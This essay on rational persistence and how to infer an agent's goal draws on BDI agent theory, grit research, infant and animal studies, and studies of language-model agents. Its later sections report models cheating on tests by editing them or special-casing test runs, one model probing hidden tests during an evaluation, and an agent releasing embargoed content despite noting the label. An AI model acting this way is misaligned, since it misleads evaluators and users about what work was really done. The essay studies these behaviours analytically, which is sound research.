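Philosophers usually discuss means-end rationality using cases where the agent thinks the means are necessary. Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills, as far as she is rational, the necessary means that are in her power. If the person knows that she can open the safe only with a key in the kitchen, she has to intend to fetch the key or stop intending to open the safe.

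This principle requires much less of her when she is guessing. She may know that entering the correct code is necessary, but she can't act on that without knowing which code is correct, and she doesn't think of any particular code as necessary. At most, the principle requires her to do something that might open the safe if she is to keep her intention to open it.

It is more plausible to require an agent to weigh what each option could achieve against what she would have to sacrifice for it than to require her to do everything that might work. Almost anything has some chance of working, so the second requirement would be too demanding. An agent who weighs her options this way can rationally give up a goal that she still thinks she might reach.

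### Goals that last until a belief changes

Designers of artificial agents have to decide when an agent should drop a goal. If it reconsiders too readily, it will finish very little, and if it never does, it can get stuck. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, deal with this by defining a *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal of bringing something about if:

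- she believes that it is not true yet;
- she has chosen that it will be true later;
- she will keep to this choice at least until she believes either that it is true or that it never will be.

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) call an agent "fanatically" committed if she drops her goals only for these two reasons. They contrast her with an agent whose commitment is *relativized*, who may also drop a goal when she believes that some other specified condition holds. For example, she might stop working on the safe if she learns that the owner has found the key.

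In Rao and Georgeff's own theory, intentions are a separate kind of attitude, alongside beliefs and goals. They represent the future as a branching tree and distinguish the branches where an action succeeds from those where it fails, so an agent can act on an intention without being certain to succeed. They point out that a thief who robs a bank, a thief who fails in the attempt and a thief who never attempts it have behaved in three distinct ways. Rao and Georgeff then define three kinds of commitment:

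- A *blindly* committed agent keeps her intention until she believes that she has achieved it.
- A *single-minded* agent also drops it if she no longer believes that she can achieve it.
- An *open-minded* agent also drops it if she no longer has the goal.

Suppose the person thinks there is a 50% chance that some four-digit code will let her open the safe, and that otherwise she can't open it at all. She keeps failing and never learns which is true. If she is fanatically or blindly committed, she will keep her goal for the rest of her life, because she never comes to believe anything that would let her drop it. If she is single-minded, she will drop it immediately, because she thinks it equally likely that she can't open the safe and so has never believed that she can.

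So it matters a lot whether an agent stops when she believes that success is impossible or when she doesn't believe that it is possible. An agent who is undecided about this will go on forever under the first rule and never start under the second. Under Rao and Georgeff's theory, she cannot even have the goal of opening the safe, because in every situation she considers possible, some course of events must lead to the safe being open. This seems too strict, as does McGinn's condition on trying, because it would exclude a mathematician who thinks her conjecture may be false.

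Relativized commitment is more flexible, because its extra condition could be about probability. But comparing two ways of failing repeatedly shows that an agent should not use the most obvious condition, which is to drop her goal when her chance of ever succeeding becomes low enough.

### When repeated failure is a reason to stop

Suppose again that there is a 50% chance that the code is one of the 10,000 four-digit codes, but the person now has time to enter them all. We can treat this as 20,000 equally likely possibilities, with a different code opening the safe in each of the first 10,000 and no code she enters opening it in the other 10,000. Each failure eliminates one code and makes each remaining possibility slightly more likely. After n failures, the chance that she will ever succeed is (10,000 − n)/(20,000 − n), and the chance that her next guess is right is 1/(20,000 − n).

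Now suppose she hits the door with a hammer instead. Each blow has a 10% chance of releasing the bolt on one model of safe, however many have failed before, and no chance on another. At first, she thinks the two models are equally likely. After n failures, the chance that she has the model a hammer can open is 0.9ⁿ/(0.9ⁿ + 1), and the chance that her next blow works is a tenth of that.

| Method | Failures so far | Chance of ever succeeding | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
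|---|---|---|---|
| Entering codes | 0 | 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Entering codes | 5,000 | 33% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Entering codes | 9,999 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,001 |
| Hitting the door | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| Hitting the door | 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| Hitting the door | 21 | 9.9% | 0.99% |

Whichever method she uses, each failure lowers her chance of ever succeeding. But a failed guess makes her next guess more likely to work, while a failed blow makes her next blow less likely to work.

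Say the safe contains £2,000 and each guess costs her 12p worth of time. Her first guess is worth only 10p on average, so if she considers one guess at a time, she will never start. But if she is prepared to go through the whole list, she has a 50% chance of finding the code, and that chance is worth £1,000. She will enter about 7,500 codes on average, because she can stop if she finds the right one. The search will therefore cost about £900 on average, so she can expect to gain about £100 by starting.

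After 5,000 failures, she has a one in three chance of finding the code, and that chance is worth about £667. Continuing will cost about £500 on average, so she can expect to gain about £167. She has already spent £600, but she can't get it back by stopping. She therefore has a better reason to continue than she had to start, even though she is less likely to succeed. As long as her costs stay the same, she should keep going until she finds the code or has entered every one on the list.

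If she uses the hammer and each blow does £20 of damage, hitting the door is worthwhile only while the next blow has at least a 1% chance of working, so she should stop after 21 failures. At that point there is still an almost 10% chance that she has the model that can open and would eventually open it if she carried on.

So she should stop hitting the door when she has a 10% chance of ever succeeding, but she should enter the last code on her list when she has a 0.01% chance. No single threshold for the chance of ever succeeding gives both answers. She needs to know whether any further course of action is worth the time and effort it will take. If she used this as the condition in a relativized commitment, she would sometimes drop a goal that she still wants to reach and doesn't believe is impossible. Under a definition that ignores time and effort, like that of a best-effort strategy, she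 would hit the door forever if she had no other way in.

She can also give up on the hammer without giving up on opening the safe. If she puts the hammer down and starts on the riddle, an observer has good evidence that she still has that goal.

### Grit

People who give up do not usually calculate like this. The runner in Faulkner's bad race slows down because her resolve weakens, but Paul and Morton (2016), in a draft of *Grit*, suggest that many people stop because they lose confidence that they will succeed if they keep trying. This might happen to a writer after another rejection from a journal. People who persevere suffer similar setbacks but respond in a way that keeps their confidence up.

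In the published version of the paper, Morton and Paul (2019) describe this as a kind of resilience to evidence. The setbacks can be evidence that a person will not succeed, but a person with grit needs more evidence than an impartial observer would before she lowers her expectations. Morton and Paul argue that this can be rational, both as a way of forming beliefs and as a way of acting. They agree that many displays of grit are irrational, as its resemblance to wishful thinking suggests.

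The person entering codes doesn't need this kind of resilience. She can accept that her chance has fallen from a half to a third and still see that she should continue. If 5,000 failures discourage her so much that she leaves, she has misjudged what the evidence means for her decision.

Resilience makes more of a difference to the person with the hammer. Suppose her first ten failures don't affect her confidence at first. If she takes them into account later, she still stops after 21 failures, so the delay costs her nothing. If she never does, she stops after 31, and the ten extra blows lose her about £65 on average. So it seems much safer to react slowly to bad news than to ignore it permanently. Reacting slowly might even help someone who tends to overreact.

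Unlike someone hitting a safe, a novelist can improve with practice, so her next book may have a better chance than the one publishers rejected. Rejections are also ambiguous, since publishers turn down good books. For both reasons, she can keep some confidence without being unreasonable.

Morton and Paul add that under severe material scarcity or oppression, it may be irrational to reason in ways that encourage grit. This is plausible, because someone who needs £65 for rent has a better reason to react early to bad news than someone who can afford to lose it. If a poor person gives up sooner than a rich one, an observer should not conclude that she cared less about the goal.

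### Language models given impossible tasks

Developers now use language models as agents, giving them *tools* such as functions that search a database or send a payment. Such an agent can waste a lot of money on a task it cannot complete. Three studies from 2026 tested whether language models notice when this happens.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models 50 planning puzzles, ten of which had no solution. One of the impossible puzzles, for example, required the model to deliver a package in a city with no truck. The models could declare a puzzle unsolvable, but they did so in only 32 of 360 attempts at the impossible ones (8.9%). They wrongly declared a solvable puzzle unsolvable just once in 1,440 attempts. So 32 of their 33 declarations were right, but when a model carried on, that was almost no evidence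 that a solution existed.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite Cohen and Levesque's principle that a rational agent drops an intention once it believes the goal is unachievable, and say these systems almost never do this. But a system that never notices the impossibility doesn't violate the principle by continuing. Many of the models also didn't continue for long. When they acted step by step, about nine in ten of the impossible puzzles they failed to recognize as impossible ended because they tried an illegal move. They checked the current state of the puzzle before only 7.3% of their moves. This looks more like losing track of the puzzle than like stubbornness. The four models were old by 2026, and none had special training in long reasoning.

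Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested nine models, most of them newer. They created 1,036 tasks by running several models on existing tasks and removing the tools that every successful run had used. Two people checked a sample of 283 and agreed that 94.7% were impossible. The researchers instructed each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. The models wrongly continued on between 23.5% (OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model) of the tasks, averaged over four collections. A run that wrongly continued used roughly two to five times as much text as one that stopped early.

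The models did much better when Cheng and colleagues divided the work between a planner and an executor. On its own, Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of the tasks. When it planned and another model carried out the plans, the figure fell to 2.6% or 4.1%, depending on the executor. This suggests that Qwen could often tell that a tool was missing if it had to list what the task required before acting. But these percentages don't prove that, because a planner that declared every task impossible would score a perfect 0%.

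*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using pairs of tasks. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always stops does well on half of the tasks but gets no pair right. Across 263 pairs, the 17 models tested averaged 80.6% when they should act and 59.1% when they should hold back. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

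Many of the changes behind the 59.1% made a request ambiguous or risky but still possible, so the figure doesn't measure how well models recognize impossible tasks. Models were best at handling missing tools. In the pairs where they completed the solvable version, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro held back every time a tool was missing. GPT-5.5 failed to hold back about 22% of the time, close to its 23.5% in Cheng and colleagues' study. So some models from the first half of 2026 could recognize this kind of impossibility quite reliably, at least in these tests.

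When a model misses the problem, its attempt can leave the user worse off. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat, and reports that it couldn't rebook. Someone who cared about the user getting home would have looked for a seat before cancelling the flight.

### What carrying on shows about the goal

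Persistence is usually a sign of commitment in people, because effort takes time and energy and they can stop. It is weaker evidence of commitment in a language model, which may continue because it hasn't detected that the task is impossible, or because it has detected this but is pursuing a goal other than the one the user set.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence of the latter. Where the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the model had received the relevant information from a tool. A model can receive information without understanding it, but in one case GPT-5.4 had evidently registered the information, since it repeated a label saying that a document was confidential and under embargo. It then produced the protected content anyway, in what looked like a finished job.

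Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a model continued without a tool it needed, and in 91 of them it gave a final answer without calling any required tool. Such an answer does nothing to achieve a task like making a payment, but if the task was to look up a fact, the model may have remembered it from training, and answering from memory is then a reasonable way to reach the goal. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this happened often. However, they describe all the wrongly continued tasks as completed correctly, which is hard to reconcile with their measuring the cost of those same runs as the cost of failing.

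A better test would be whether a system's persistence depends on its chances of success. Researchers could give the same system the list of codes and the hammer, explain the odds and costs, and let it decide when to stop. An agent pursuing the £2,000 that understands the odds will work through thousands of wrong codes but put the hammer down after about 20 blows. A system that stops after 20 failures at both tasks, or never stops at either, may still have the goal, but it isn't using its failures to decide how to pursue it.

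## Pursuing a goal whose achievement the agent cannot check

An agent can adjust how it pursues a goal in response to its failures only if it finds out about them, and some people never do. A woman of 80 might put money into a trust for grandchildren who don't exist yet, knowing she will never meet them. She is plainly trying to provide for them, even though she will never learn whether the money reached them or did them any good.

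### The carbon copier

Davidson (1980), in *Intending*, gives a similar example, in which a man writes a will to provide for his children. He may doubt until he dies that the will is going to work, but if he is providing for them, Davidson says, he is certainly doing so intentionally. Some readers might object that nobody can now be providing for someone's future welfare, so Davidson adds the example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies. If the marks are reaching the bottom sheet, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is.

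Davidson was arguing against the view, which many philosophers associate with Elizabeth Anscombe, that anyone who is doing something intentionally knows, without having to observe herself, that she is doing it. The view is plausible for simple actions. As Stathopoulos points out in *Knowing Achievements*, it seems incoherent that someone could be intentionally sawing a plank while unaware of sawing it. But Anscombe herself raised harder cases. *Ballistic Action*, a book chapter on the problem, mentions her example of painting a wall yellow. It is hard to see how the painter could know she is doing this without looking at the colour of the wall.

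Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, describes a reply by Michael Thompson and Will Small that depends on whether the copier can try again. Normally he would check the bottom sheet and write again if any copies were missing. In that case he knows that he is making ten copies even during a first attempt that doesn't get through the stack, just as someone can know that she is driving to a friend's house while taking a wrong turn. But if he has only one attempt, he doesn't know that he is making ten copies. Thompson and Small say that his success would then be luck, like winning a lottery, so he wouldn't have made the copies intentionally.

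Kirley objects that the one-shot copier's success would show an ability that he could use again, while a lottery winner's would not. The difference isn't just a matter of odds. In one of Kirley's examples, a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins unless that number comes up. She has an 83% chance of winning, but if she wins, it is still by luck. Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, discuss the baseball player Albert Pujols, who got a hit in about 36% of his official turns at bat in 2003. They think he got many of those hits intentionally, because the hits came from years of practice and great control, but that he failed too often to know during a swing that he was getting one.

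Surveys have not settled the matter. Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020), in *Intentional action without knowledge*, gave non-specialists stories about skilled and habitual actions. In various scenarios, most participants thought a person could act intentionally without knowing what she was doing. But experiments by Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, suggest that some kinds of luck in what a person believes can count against both her know-how and her acting intentionally.

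Stathopoulos defends Anscombe differently. He classes making ten copies as an *achievement*, like winning a race, because someone is making ten copies only if she will end up having made them. One could therefore say that nobody intentionally wins a race. A runner intentionally competes, perhaps ferociously, and may end up having won. This seems a serious drawback of defending Anscombe's principle this way, since people train for years to win races.

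The dispute is about whether the copier makes the ten copies intentionally if he succeeds. Everyone involved describes him as aiming at ten copies, so the dispute matters less than it might seem for identifying his goal. Davidson remarks in another essay, *Agency*, that all the copier knows is that he is trying. So an agent can know what it is trying to do without knowing whether it is succeeding. An observer learns more about the goal from a copier who looks at the bottom sheet and writes again than from one who tries only once, because the first copier's second attempt depends on how many copies he still needs.

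### Four ways to tell a goal from its check

The man making copies wants ten legible ones, and he checks by looking at the bottom sheet. He would have to be very careless to misjudge whether he had succeeded. The person who can't see the safe could more easily be wrong, because she has only the keypad's unreliable green light to tell her whether it is unlocked. As long as the light turns green exactly when the bolt opens, entering codes is a way of getting both, and an onlooker can't tell whether she wants an open safe or a green light.

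If she is pursuing the open safe itself, she could be expected to meet four criteria:

- Her conduct changes with her beliefs about what opens the safe.
- She would refuse to turn on the light without opening the safe.
- She pays for better information about the safe when it would help her open it.
- She doesn't stop merely because the light has come on.

How an agent responds to new information can show which goal she is pursuing. Suppose she is entering codes on a keypad that controls both the bolt of a safe and a light. A technician then tells her that a lever now works the bolt and the keypad works only the light. If she believes him and pulls the lever, she is after the safe. If she keeps entering codes, she is probably after the light. This test requires news that affects only one of the two goals. A tip that the code starts with a 7 would be equally useful for both, so her response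 to it wouldn't show which one she wanted.

But passing this test doesn't show that she wants the safe open for its own sake. Suppose a decorator's customer will inspect the work before paying. The decorator may switch to a better primer when he learns that his cheap one peels, but still use the cheap one behind the radiators, where the customer won't look. He pursues a well-painted wall only when he expects it to affect the inspection. An agent can also fail the test while pursuing the goal, because it has no decisions left to make. Once the woman of 80 has signed papers that she can't change, nothing she learns about trusts will affect what she does. An observer would have to ask what she would have done if she had learned it earlier.

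Now suppose a switch under the desk turns on the light without moving the bolt. Someone who wants only the light should use the switch, since it saves her hours of work. If she refuses, that is some evidence that she wants the safe open, but she may just be afraid of getting caught or have promised not to touch the wiring.

She could also use the switch while still trying to open the safe. Suppose her employer will send her home at noon unless the light is on. She might turn it on so that she has the afternoon to look for the real code. This would be dishonest, and her employer would have good reason to stop trusting her, but she would be faking the check to help her open the safe.

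Suppose the open safe is worth £2,000 to her. The light has come on, but she thinks there is a 20% chance that the safe is still shut. If it is, another £300 worth of her time would give her a 50% chance of opening it. Without knowing whether it is shut, she should stop, because the extra work would gain her only 0.2 × 0.5 × £2,000 = £200 on average. A camera on the door would let her do the extra work only if the safe was shut, so it would be worth 0.2 × (£1,000 − £300) = £140 to her. The camera would be worth nothing to someone who only wanted a green light, because the light is already on.

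If she had no time left, the camera couldn't help her open the safe, so refusing to pay for it wouldn't show that she wasn't trying to open it. The one-shot copier is in the same position, since looking at the bottom sheet can't help him make more copies. And a colleague who merely hopes she gets in might pay for the camera out of curiosity. Buying information about an outcome shows that someone cares about it, but that person may not be doing anything to bring it about.

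Continuing past the check can't be a strict requirement for trying to achieve the goal. With the same numbers, if she can't get a camera, she should stop when the light comes on, even though she doubts the light and wants the safe open. An agent can also continue for reasons unrelated to the goal. A machine that enters every code on a list will carry on after the light comes on if it can't detect the light.

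A more informative test is whether she stops sooner when she trusts the light more. If she learned that the chance of a false signal was 40%, carrying on would cost £300 and gain her £400 on average, so she should carry on. Someone who just wanted the light to come on would stop when it did, whatever the chance of a false signal.

The criteria are most useful together, because the innocent explanations for meeting them differ. Fear of getting caught might explain why she leaves the switch alone, but not why she buys a camera. None of the criteria helps, though, if it has never occurred to her that the light could be wrong. She will then treat the light and the safe as the same thing, and her conduct will fit both descriptions. Perhaps neither description is more accurate until she finds out that the light and the safe can differ and has to choose between them.

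### Why training leaves the question open

Suppose developers train a system to use the keypad and reward it whenever the light comes on. In a million rounds of training, the light comes on when the bolt opens and never otherwise. A system that pursued the light would have earned as much reward as one that pursued the open safe. If an observer thought beforehand that the two goals were equally likely, he should still think so afterwards, because the training record would be the same either way. Which goal the system learns will depend on factors such as which is easier to learn, and the developers may not know that.

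Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this happening in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a neural network by rewarding it only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The network still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

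*Goal misgeneralization* happens when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. A system that got stuck or ran into the first obstacle would instead show a failure of ability. That failure would be less worrying, because a competent system with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

"Running to the end" could still mean either moving right or going to the wall at the end, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. On all 114 occasions when the network reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve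 the part that chooses actions. The two parts had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin, so it may be a mistake to assume that a learned system has a single goal.

In another of their experiments, the researchers rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call this a mistake, because training had not determined whether the colour or the shape mattered.

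Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original finding and showed that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to produce a network that could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a method that keeps learning in the new levels without information about their rewards.

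However, the first two remedies work because the reward in CoinRun depended on the coin itself. If the developers of the keypad system reward the light, adding rounds in which the light and the bolt disagree will make things worse, because the system gets more reward in those rounds by pursuing the light. Langosco and colleagues make a related distinction. A system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly by the standard used in training, while one that exploits a badly chosen reward scores well, so only the first kind of failure will show up in the score.

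The networks trained on CoinRun were small and could only play games, so these results are little evidence of how often language models learn the wrong goal. But developers also train language models on signals that they can check automatically, such as whether a program passes its tests. A program that passes its tests is usually correct, so it is hard to know whether a model has learned to write correct programs or just to pass the tests.

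### When the tests contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks that came with a written description and a set of tests, and deliberately altered the tests so that no program could both fit the description and pass. In the *one-off* version, they changed the expected result of a single test. In the *conflicting* version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that the same operation had to give two different results. A model that passes must have departed from the description, so the researchers count its pass rate as its cheating rate.

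There were 349 tasks based on real faults in open-source software and 103 based on harder programming puzzles, each in both versions. In the main experiments, the models had strict instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test was inconsistent with the description.

OpenAI's GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off software-fault tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some models changed the tests, and others wrote code that behaved differently during testing.

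The 54% for contradictory tests seems more telling than the 76% for a single altered test. If a single test conflicts with the description, a programmer might reasonably suspect that the description is out of date and that the test reflects what the user wants. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 followed the altered test and explained that this would preserve compatibility with older programs. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model invented this justification or misunderstood the task. Such an explanation is much less plausible when two tests require opposite results from the same operation, because no sensible program could give both.

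ImpossibleBench comes close to testing whether an agent will fake the check. A low cheating rate is weak evidence, as leaving the hidden switch alone was weak evidence of wanting the safe open, because the agent may have been unable to cheat. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero because the models could no longer see what they had to match. A less capable model may also cheat less because it isn't good at cheating. More capable models generally cheated more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

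A high cheating rate doesn't prove that a model has a settled preference for passing tests. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. One of the looser versions told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, so a model that cheated was doing part of what the user had asked. But GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to follow the description and leave the tests alone.

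In the main experiments, a model that submitted a correct program was told that it had failed and had to continue. Zhong and colleagues also tried letting the models end the task by flagging it for a human. On the conflicting software faults, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. GPT-5 may have preferred an honest report to a false pass, or it may have been looking for any acceptable way to finish and found flagging the easiest. Researchers could test this by making flagging more laborious than cheating and seeing whether GPT-5 still flagged the task.

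### Scoring a model that cheats

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

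The estimate depends enormously on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A model might, for example, do ten runs on tasks of the same length, succeeding honestly in four, failing honestly in two and cheating in four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% (4 out of 6) if the researchers discard the cheating runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. So tasks of this length are too long for the model only if cheating counts as failure.

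Each scoring rule implies a different view of what counts as attempting the task. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard practice, treats obeying the rules as part of the task. A model that breaks them hasn't done what it was supposed to do, just as someone who turns on the green light hasn't opened the safe. This makes sense for judging whether a user would get the work he asked for. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating.

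Discarding the runs in which a model cheats treats them as if it had never attempted the task, so they don't count as evidence of whether it could have succeeded. This would give a fair estimate if the model cheated at random. But if it cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes tasks it would have failed, and the estimate of 71 hours is too high. METR also found that discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

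Counting cheating as success treats a passing score as the goal. That could be useful for someone who wants to know how well a model can get past a scoring system, but it shows very little about how well the model writes software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's tasks as taking people between a few minutes and a day, so a figure of over 270 hours is also far beyond anything METR tested directly.

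No single rule is likely to fit every run. A model might work honestly for a long time, fail, and only then cheat. It did try to do the task in the permissive sense, and calling the run a failure is accurate. Zhong and colleagues found some sign of this pattern. When they let models submit several times and told them which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on the conflicting software faults rose from 33% to 38%. Another model might look for the answers immediately and never attempt the task. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol use intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests, which was an effort to get better information about the check rather than the task.

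METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. It notes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

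Researchers could learn more by closing the loopholes and giving the model the same tasks again. If it solved most of the tasks on which it had cheated, 11.3 hours would underestimate its ability, and it would have been cheating on work it could do. If it failed most of them, that figure would be about right. Researchers would still have to find out whether the model was trying the second time.

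## Inferring a goal from a failed attempt

A person who opens a safe and takes the money was probably after the money, but if she fails to open it, an observer has to infer her goal from how she tried. Children can do something like this by 18 months, and experiments with children and animals have helped identify which features of a failed attempt reveal its goal.

### Toddlers who complete what an adult could not

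In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 40 children aged 18 months with five objects he had built so that the children could not have seen them before. One was a toy dumbbell that came apart if someone pulled hard on both ends. The other four involved pushing a recessed button with a stick, hanging a loop on a prong, lowering beads into a cylinder and fitting a square with a hole in it over a peg.

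Ten children saw an adult complete each act. Another ten saw him try each act three times and fail each time, without commenting or looking disappointed. For example, his hand slipped off the dumbbell, and his stick missed the button to the left, then to the right, then above. A third group saw him handle the objects without seeming to aim at anything, and the last group saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

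| What the children saw | Average number of acts completed, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Adult completes the act | 3.8 |
| Adult tries and fails | 4.0 |
| Adult handles the objects aimlessly | 1.0 |
| No demonstration | 1.2 |

The children who had seen only failures did as well as those who had seen the acts completed. They were also about as quick, and Meltzoff found no sign on the videotapes that they were working by trial and error. They could have copied the adult's misses instead. In the third group, nine of the ten children copied at least one of his aimless movements, so children of this age do imitate pointless actions when they see no better way to interpret what the adult is doing.

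A sceptic could say that the failed attempts only showed the children which parts belong together. This worry is reasonable for the beads. Their tip crossed the rim of the cylinder in the failed attempts, while in the aimless version they mostly landed beside it. A child who saw the failures might have noticed that the beads would fit inside, without thinking about what the adult wanted.

The worry is less serious for the dumbbell, which Meltzoff tested again with 60 other children. Half of them watched a person's hand slip off the ends, and half watched mechanical pincers make nearly the same movements. Of the 30 who watched the person, 18 then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 3 of the 30 who watched the machine. Both groups paid close attention, so the movements alone don't seem to have suggested the act. But the machine differed from a person in many ways, and the experiment doesn't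 show which differences mattered.

Meltzoff thinks the children saw the adult's actions as having goals, but he leaves open whether they also thought an intention in the adult's mind caused the actions.

He also notes that the adult was an accomplice who was only pretending to try to pull the dumbbell apart. The children therefore inferred a goal that the adult didn't have. They could hardly have done better, since the adult was imitating a real attempt as closely as he could. An agent that wants to look incapable could mislead an observer in the same way.

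### Unwilling or unable

Other experiments examine the opposite mistake, in which an observer thinks an agent can't succeed when it actually isn't trying. Behne and colleagues (2005) had an adult hand toys to infants. Sometimes she didn't hand one over, either because she was unwilling (for example, she teased the infant with it) or because she was unable (she clumsily dropped it). Infants of nine months and older reached for the toy and looked away more when she was unwilling. Six-month-olds showed no such difference.

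In 2004, Call, Hare and colleagues reported a similar experiment with chimpanzees in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*. *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. A person fed 12 zoo chimpanzees pieces of fruit through a hole in a transparent panel, but sometimes failed to deliver a piece. In the teasing condition, he brought the fruit close and pulled it back. In the clumsy condition, he dropped it, and in the blocked condition, he couldn't get it through the hole. The chimpanzee got no fruit in any of these trials, so it couldn't tell the conditions apart by the outcome.

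Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, summarizes the result as impatience with the unwilling actions and patience with the unable ones. He was one of the original researchers. The details that Völter and colleagues give for the teasing condition are less tidy:

- The chimpanzees begged and made demands more often when the person teased them than when the hole was blocked, but not significantly more than when he was clumsy.
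- They left sooner when he teased them than when he was clumsy, but not significantly sooner than when the hole was blocked.

Each of these differences has a simpler explanation. Chimpanzees might beg less at a blocked hole because they can see that no fruit will fit through it, and they might stay longer with a clumsy person because dropped food is interesting. A single measure that separated teasing from both the blocked hole and the clumsy person would have been more convincing.

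Studies of other species have found similar differences, sometimes in very small samples. Völter and colleagues list studies of six capuchin monkeys, three African grey parrots and 21 horses. Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, tested 15 Tonkean macaques, which tried to grab a raisin from the experimenter's hand more when she teased them than when a shutter closed the hole. Canteloup and Meunier (2019), in *Correction*, redid the analysis to fix errors in their statistics. The grabbing result held, but the corrected abstract no longer mentions differences in threats and signs of frustration. Grabbing is weak evidence, because a closed shutter makes it pointless whatever the experimenter wants.

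The best evidence comes from dogs. In an earlier study of 51 dogs, the experimenter had said "ha-ha!" when teasing and "oops!" when dropping the food, so the dogs might have been reacting to her voice. Völter and colleagues had their experimenter stay silent, made sure the dogs couldn't reach dropped food, and registered their predictions in advance. They also used software to track the dogs' movements in three dimensions, so that the results didn't depend only on people scoring videos. Across two experiments with 96 dogs, the dogs reacted more impatiently when an experimenter wouldn't feed them than when she couldn't. But when they could later choose between experimenters, they showed no measurable preference for the one who had tried to feed them.

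Povinelli doubts that experiments of this kind can show that animals think about mental states. He argues that anything an animal infers about a mental state must depend on what it perceives, and that what it perceives is enough to explain its behaviour. For example, a dog might have learned that food which comes close and then jerks away rarely arrives. Pretot et al. (2018) describe many of the findings about animals as mixed. But we can ask how a failed attempt reveals its goal without settling this dispute. Whatever the dogs were thinking, something in the experimenter's movements or surroundings distinguished a failed attempt from a refusal, because the dogs had no other information.

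### Cues that an agent is trying

These experiments, and a few related ones, point to four cues:

- Correction after an error. A stick that lands to the left of a button and then to the right of it is probably aimed at the button. If it landed in the same place every time, an onlooker might think it was meant to go there.
- A change of method. Tomasello describes a study in which a person failed to open one of two plastic eggs, for example by banging it or biting it, and handled the other without interest. Apes of four species could tell which egg contained food. Banging and biting have little in common except that either might open an egg.
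- Stopping once the goal is reached. Some of Meltzoff's toddlers lost their own grip on the dumbbell. They immediately pulled harder, and stopped when it came apart. A child who just enjoyed pulling would have had no reason to stop then.
- Sensitivity to obstacles. Canteloup and Meunier describe a study by Gergely and colleagues in which 14-month-olds watched an adult turn on a light with her forehead. When her hands had been free, 69% of the infants copied this, but only 21% did when her hands had been occupied. The obstacle explained the odd method, so the infants had no reason to think that using her forehead was part of the goal.

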